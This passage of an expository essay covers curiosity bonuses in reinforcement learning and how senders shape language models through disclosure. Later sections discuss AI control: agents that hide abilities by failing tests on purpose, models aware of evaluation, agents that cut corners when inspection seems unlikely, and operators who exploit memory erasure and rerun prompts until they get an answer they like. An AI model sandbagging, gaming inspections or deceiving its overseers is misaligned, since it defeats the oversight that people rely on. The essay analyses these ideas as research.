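With the TV present, rewarding prediction error hurt the agent instead of helping it. The images probably also made the task harder to learn, even without a curiosity bonus. In an easier set of mazes, adding the TV lowered the score of the agent with no bonus from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6.

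Even in mazes without a TV, the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition, because it could not predict what firing would look like.

In these experiments the researchers controlled what appeared on the screen, and the agent often controlled when it changed. A sender in the researchers' position can draw the agent to a place or an option by attaching unpredictable images to it, even if the images contain no information about the agent's task.

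### Surprising observations and useful ones

Another kind of bonus rewards *information gain*, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about something it wants to learn. The Saturday prize shows the difference. Suppose the agent knows the odds, so its predictions can't improve, and its prediction error is the *surprisal* of each observation, $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what it saw. Its expected bonus is then the entropy of the observations, measured in bits:

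| What the sender shows | Bonus for surprisal | Bonus for information about the prize |
|---|---|---|
| The result, all at once | 1 | 1 |
| The gradual tree | 1.81 | 1 |
| The gradual tree and ten unrelated coin tosses | 11.81 | 1 |

In the gradual tree, learning which bag the organiser has chosen gives one bit of surprisal but only 0.19 bits of information about the prize. The unrelated tosses have no value to the agent that values information about the prize, and they would not entertain Ely and colleagues' audience. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent that values surprisal would give up almost one unit of task reward to watch these tosses.

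The prior limits how much information the sender can offer about the prize in total. But if the agent discounts later rewards, the sender can attract it by offering the same information sooner.

### Remedies for the noisy TV

Information gain is hard to calculate for a large neural network, so most remedies approximate it. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) train the agent to predict both the next image and how noisy it will be, then subtract the predicted noise from the bonus. In grid mazes with a TV, their agent kept exploring, while the ordinary curious agent did not.

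In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, since practice doesn't improve predictions of pure noise. Improvement is hard to measure, however, because the error on a noisy observation can fall by luck. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a bonus for the fall in error after a single update and found that it left the agent's model less accurate, on average, than random exploration did.

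In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the agent's model would have made, and reward the agent when the current model's error is lower than that prediction. They prove, under assumptions about the form of the noise, that this bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero. Their agent explored more of a 3D maze than the agents it was compared with, but they describe robust exploration as an open problem.

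*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests treating prediction error as a *potential*, rewarding the agent when the error rises and penalizing it when the error falls. The agent gains reward when it turns to the TV and loses reward when it looks away, so it can't accumulate reward by watching. *CDE* (2025), which uses a curiosity bonus to train language models, takes the blunter approach of capping the bonus at a fraction of the task reward.

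Some recent methods work well despite noise. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) visited every part of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. But simple prediction error remains competitive in environments without such noise. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), Keller, Kutscher and colleagues compared 24 exploration objectives and found that the curiosity family was the strongest overall. Simple prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools.

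Their agents learn an exploration policy from the bonus and a separate task policy from the task reward. With this separation, a noisy TV could still waste exploration time and distort what the agent learns about its world, but it would not add to the value of any option when the agent performs its task.

### Rewards for being sure

Many agents can't observe the full state of the world. A robot may know its position only through noisy sensors, so it plans using a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, the action's expected reward is $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$. This is linear in the belief, so the robot looks for information only when it expects to use it.

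For a robot whose job is to map a building or track a target, being well informed is part of the task. Designers of such robots often reward the belief directly, an approach that *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) traces to work by Araya and colleagues in 2010. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\rho(b_t)\big)\Big]$$

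where $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\rho$ is the reward for the belief. This is belief-based utility, written into the agent by its designer.

Suppose $\rho$ penalizes the agent by 0.1 for each bit of entropy in its belief at each date, and the agent doesn't discount. It can take a sure 0.55 or gamble on a fair coin that pays 1 or 0. If it takes the sure amount, it still sees the coin's result on Friday. If taking the gamble means seeing the result on Wednesday, the agent avoids one bit of uncertainty on that date. This raises the gamble's value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the agent chooses it. With the gradual tree, the gain is only 0.02, so the agent takes the sure amount.

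Another common choice of $\rho$ penalises the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the agent's belief and a target belief, and it would lead the same agent to make the opposite kind of mistake. If the target is one half, the penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid early news. As with the Kreps-Porteus agent, convexity makes the agent prefer early resolution, and concavity makes it prefer late resolution. Older planning methods required $\rho$ to be convex or to change at a limited rate, but *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) introduced a method that handles any continuous $\rho$, so designers can now build either preference into an agent.

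The sender might be an operator who decides which sensors work in which places, or a map service that decides when to send updates. The sender can draw the robot away from a route that serves its task better by offering an early measurement along another route. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only the task, or weaken the effect by rewarding each reduction in entropy instead of penalizing the remaining entropy at every date. Without discounting, the reductions add up to the same total no matter when the information arrives, as long as the robot ends up equally well informed.

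However, removing every bonus can make a robot worse at its job. In *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a simulated robot had to find its way to a target in a kitchen, such as a fridge that was often out of view at the start. When the robot started 1.26 metres away, an exploration bonus raised its successes from 7 to 12 out of 15 attempts. The bonus made no difference at shorter distances.

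## Choosing what a language model sees, and when

A designer who writes down a robot's reward can tell from the formula whether the timing of information matters to the robot. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, has no such formula because training shapes its behaviour indirectly, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it responds to information. Most of the model's information about a particular case comes from its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers, so whoever writes the prompt is the sender.

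### How far language models move

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, put language models on both sides of a persuasion problem. The sender argued for a claim taken from datasets of human debates and arguments. The receiver gave its view on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows the average shift towards the claim over 475 cases, with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender:

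| Receiver | One round of argument | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Other senders shifted the Llama receiver's view less. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted it by 1.04 points and GPT-4o by 0.62. In a separate check, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations and generally found the Llama receiver's changes of view reasonable in direction and size.

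A Bayesian receiver would probably move less than Mistral did. If it knows that the sender will always argue for the claim, it treats a weak argument as evidence against the claim, so its belief should rise on average only if the arguments are better than it expected. The answer on the seven-point scale is an action, not a belief, so the average answer could shift somewhat even if the average belief did not. Even so, a shift of 1.48 points after one message suggests that Mistral adjusts little for the sender's motive. Cheng and You acknowledge that their receivers are not perfectly Bayesian. The senders also did not commit to a disclosure plan, so the experiment is closer to a test of one-sided argument than to a test of the prosecutor's investigation.

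### An announced rule that binds nobody

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the persuader describe its disclosure rule inside the message. In their example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance the seller is lying about it. The buyer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how much to trust the claim that the car is good.

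They tested DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5 and three smaller models as receivers. Some receivers also got an explanation of Bayesian persuasion. With GPT-5 as the persuader and the receivers' payoffs stated in the prompt, the average acceptance rates were:

| Message | Receivers with the explanation | Receivers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain appeal | 50% | 75% |
| Rhetorical appeal | 55% | 67% |
| Announced rule in everyday language | 87% | 85% |
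| Announced rule with the arithmetic | 98% | 98% |

The explanation made receivers warier of plain appeals but did not protect them against an announced rule. He and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to genuine Bayesian reasoning. The receivers may well have done the arithmetic correctly, but the theory gives them no reason to believe the rule.

Suppose 30 percent of cars are good and the buyer needs to be at least half sure. A seller who is bound to call three sevenths of the bad cars good makes a sale 60 percent of the time, as often as the prosecutor wins a conviction. If the seller only announces this rate and then calls every car good, a buyer who believes the announcement will buy every car. This is more than the concave envelope allows, because the seller is deceiving the buyer.

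### Wording that changes the starting belief

A prompt can also change the receiver's prior. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) model a sender that chooses both a *framing*, such as an advertising slogan, and a disclosure plan. The framing is the same in every state, so it carries no evidence, but it affects the belief the receiver starts from. They used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate how customers would react to slogans, so their experiments do not directly show how models choose for themselves. Their theorems apply to any receiver whose prior depends on wording.

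In the courtroom example, suppose carefully chosen wording raises the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.4, although 30 percent of defendants are still guilty. The prosecutor can now report two thirds of the innocent defendants as guilty, and the judge convicts 77 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

The wording can just as easily hurt the sender. If it lowers the judge's prior to 0.29, a "guilty" result under the original plan raises her belief only to 0.488, and she convicts nobody. A prosecutor who noticed this could adjust the plan and still get 58.6 percent of defendants convicted. Dütting and colleagues prove that, in general, the sender's payoff can jump when the prior changes slightly if the disclosure plan is fixed, but it changes smoothly if the sender chooses the best plan for each prior.

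### When exact information spoils a bargain

Companies increasingly use language models to trade or negotiate for them. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in small markets, with copies of the same model on every side. They kept the rules and instructions fixed and varied only what each agent learned about the others.

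With partial disclosure, agents in a trading game learned how the other side ranked the goods, those in a bargaining game learned whether any price would benefit both sides, and those in an auction learned the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. With full disclosure, agents in all three games learned the exact figures.

| Game and measure | Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
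|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Bargaining, score from 0 to 1 | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The bargaining score is 1 when the two sides split the gains equally and 0 when they fail to agree.

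Exact figures help an agent find a good trade, but they also let it work out how much it can demand. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this and try to take most of the gain, the buyer might bid 50 while the seller asks for 70. In this one-shot auction they cannot revise their prices, so they lose a trade worth 40. In the trading game, Erdogan and colleagues found that full disclosure led several models to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total.

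An operator therefore cannot assume that a disclosure plan that works for one model will work for another, even from the same company.

### A governor that selects the history

An operator can also steer a group by choosing which parts of its shared history each agent sees. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) trained a separate program, the governor, to do this. A later version of the study appeared as *Adaptive Information Modulation* (2026).

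Twenty copies of Llama-3-70B played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a random network. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In each of 20 periods, the governor decided what each agent would see about past play. It could not change the payoffs or choose anyone's move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with the group's total points as its reward.

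| What the agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the governor selected | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves, plus their own and their neighbours' general record | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves, plus their own and their partner's overall record | 11% | 4% |

The same fact can encourage or discourage cooperation, depending on what else the agent sees. In preliminary trials, an agent that saw only that both players had just cooperated always cooperated again. If it also saw that it and its neighbours had rarely cooperated in the past, it always defected.

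*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) reports that the governor learned to take advantage of this. Early on, it sometimes showed agents only their last moves, and sometimes showed the two partners in a game different information. As cooperation spread, it mostly showed agents their neighbourhood's record, which was encouraging by then.

The governor gave agents only true reports but selectively left information out. Chen and colleagues' published sample prompt does not mention a governor, so an agent had no cue to wonder why part of the record was missing. A Bayesian agent that knew about the governor would treat a missing neighbourhood record as a sign that its neighbours were defecting, which would probably weaken the effect of the omission.

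The experiment is also narrow, with one model, one game and ten runs for each condition. Heydari notes that the comparison with fixed disclosure rules does not isolate the value of responding to events, because the researchers did not test the governor against the best schedule set in advance.

The agents were also sensitive to wording. With no history, they always defected, but they cooperated about half the time once the researchers added a sentence telling them to act as if they were taking part. When the prompt gave past cooperation as a percentage, the agents' behavior changed abruptly at thresholds such as 70 percent, so the researchers replaced the percentages with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often".

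### More history can make a group worse off

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many of the other agents' past moves each agent could see. They ran 1,080 episodes of six games with groups of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents. Seeing more moves tended to help, or made no difference, when an agent's own interest matched the group's. It tended to hurt when agents could benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. In one such game, the group did best when no agent could see any other agent's moves, because agents that could see them mostly copied low contributions.

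The arrangement of the links also affected group welfare. In the three games where private and group interests conflicted, splitting the agents into two clusters joined by a bridge reduced group welfare by 13 to 33 percent compared with the best arrangement of the same number of links.

Training can change how a model reacts to history. *Coopshift* (2026) compared models from seven families before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In six of the seven, showing the models more history reduced cooperation more after this training than before it.

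Disclosure can also change behaviour without changing the final result. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a simulated sustainability game in which researchers told agents the true state of a shared resource that they could not repair. When the resource was plentiful, informed agents preserved 57 percent of their environment, compared with 73 percent for uninformed agents. When it was scarce, informed agents attacked each other 223 times, compared with 284 times for uninformed agents. With or without this information, every group that started with a scarce resource died out and every group that started with a plentiful one survived.

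### Useful news and a taste for timing

In all these group experiments, agents could use what they learned in their next move, so the results do not show whether language models care, for its own sake, whether uncertainty resolves early or late, all at once or gradually. Ilami and Heydari compared schedules that delivered the same amount of information evenly, mostly early or mostly late. They found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons, but with only 12 runs per condition they could have missed a real effect. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because earlier information gave the agents longer to act on it. Cheng and You's extra rounds do not isolate timing either, since each round added new arguments.

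Studies of patience measure how much an agent discounts payments that arrive later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models discount later payments three to eight times less steeply than people do. A patient agent could still prefer to learn the result early or late, and its discount rate does not show which.

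### Where an operator differs from the textbook sender

The textbook sender controls one source of information and meets the receiver once. A language model's operator may write the entire prompt, erase the model's memory and run the same case again. Like Pan and colleagues' sender, the operator can measure how much evidence the model needs before it acts, and the model learns nothing between attempts. The operator can also keep only the answers it likes. A model that agrees to a request 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of agreeing at least once in twenty independent runs, even if the evidence never changes.

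Erasing a model's memory also removes the penalty for breaking a promise to it. A novelist who always reveals a surprise culprit loses her readers' trust, but a model whose memory is erased each time has no record of earlier deceptions.

However, the model may not believe what the operator announces, and it usually cannot check. It may also work out the true rule from its context. Suppose the car seller announces the three-sevenths rule but calls every car good. Under the announced rule, 60 percent of reports should be favourable, so the probability of ten in a row is about 0.6 percent. A model that can see all ten has good reason to doubt the seller. The operator can clear the earlier reports from the prompt, but the model may need them for its work.

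A model may also recognise that it is being tested, in which case the operator can no longer hide whether the task is real. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) cites research on models that are aware of being evaluated and on models that underperform strategically.

### Why full disclosure need not be best

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an operator who does not know what an AI agent wants or can do. The operator commits to a rule that sets the agent's rewards or permissions based on what the agent reports about itself. The agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks. The rule must give the agent reason to report honestly and to follow the operator's recommendations, and it must also deter the agent from lying first and then disobeying.

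In one example, the operator knows neither the agent's ability nor its bias, which is the gap between the action the agent prefers and the one the operator wants. If more capable agents are less biased, the operator wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability. The operator then does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the operator wants to restrict them, so they pretend to be less capable. The operator then gains nothing by asking about ability and can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

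In this model, the operator's message depends only on the agent's own report, so it can recommend an action but cannot tell the agent anything new about the world. Tian extends the problem over time and lets the operator choose how to use and disclose the evidence from monitoring. Better monitoring never hurts the operator in this framework, because the operator can always blur the evidence. Disclosing all of the evidence can still be a mistake, because what the operator reveals now affects the permissions it grants later, and an agent that foresees this may change what it reports or does now. Selective disclosure can then be better, even if the extra information would have improved a single decision considered in isolation.

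A one-date example shows a related conflict. An agent gains 1 by cutting corners on a task, but if the operator inspects that task, the agent loses future permissions worth 3. It therefore works honestly if it thinks the chance of an inspection is at least one third, but the operator can inspect only 20 percent of tasks.

| What the operator discloses | Tasks done honestly |
|---|---|
| Exactly which tasks it will inspect | 20% |
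| Only the overall inspection rate | 0% |
| A warning on every inspected task and on half of the others | 60% |

The last plan uses the prosecutor's strategy. After a warning, the chance of inspection is exactly one third, just enough to make the agent work honestly. If the agent can recognise inspections itself, honest work falls back to 20 percent whatever the operator says.

### A test with equal odds

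An experiment could measure a model's taste for timing directly. The researcher offers it an even chance of 100 points or a sure amount, and varies the sure amount to find where the model switches from one to the other. The model chooses before it receives any signal and has nothing to decide afterwards. The odds and the payment date stay fixed, and only the disclosure schedule changes. Some of the models from earlier sections predict these switching points:

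| Agent | All early | All late | Gradual (3/4 or 1/4 first) | Good news in steps | Bad news in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected winnings | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Kreps-Porteus, with $\Phi$ as the square | 70.7 | 50 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Counts disappointments double | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Square-root news utility, no loss aversion | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 |

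The last row treats the 100-point prize as one unit when calculating news utility. A model's tastes may not match any of these rows, so the experiment should estimate the switching points without assuming that they match one.

The points must matter to the model without making early news useful. For example, the model could exchange them for extra computing time on a later task, but it should not see that task or plan for it until after the payment date. Every schedule should contain the same number of messages of similar length, with neutral messages where there is no news, because a longer prompt might itself affect the choice.

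The researcher should also ask the model for its chance of winning under each schedule. If the answers differ, the model may be misjudging the odds rather than expressing a preference. The researcher should vary the order of the options too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that about half the time, Qwen3-4B chose an investment that could not pay out before its deadline, mainly because of where the option appeared in the prompt.

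As in Nielsen's experiments with people, the researcher should sometimes vary when the draw happens and sometimes vary only when the model learns the result. It is also useful to compare schedules that the prompt describes with schedules that unfold during a long task. "Wednesday" and "Friday" in a single prompt are only words, and a model trained on human writing might just repeat what people tend to say about waiting.

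If the true choice rates were 45 and 55 percent, the experiment would need about 390 independent runs per schedule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The runs should use many different wordings, since repeating one prompt shows only how the model responds to that prompt. If the switching point were still 56 with early disclosure and 50 with late disclosure, an operator could offer a sure 53 and change the model's usual choice by changing the disclosure date.
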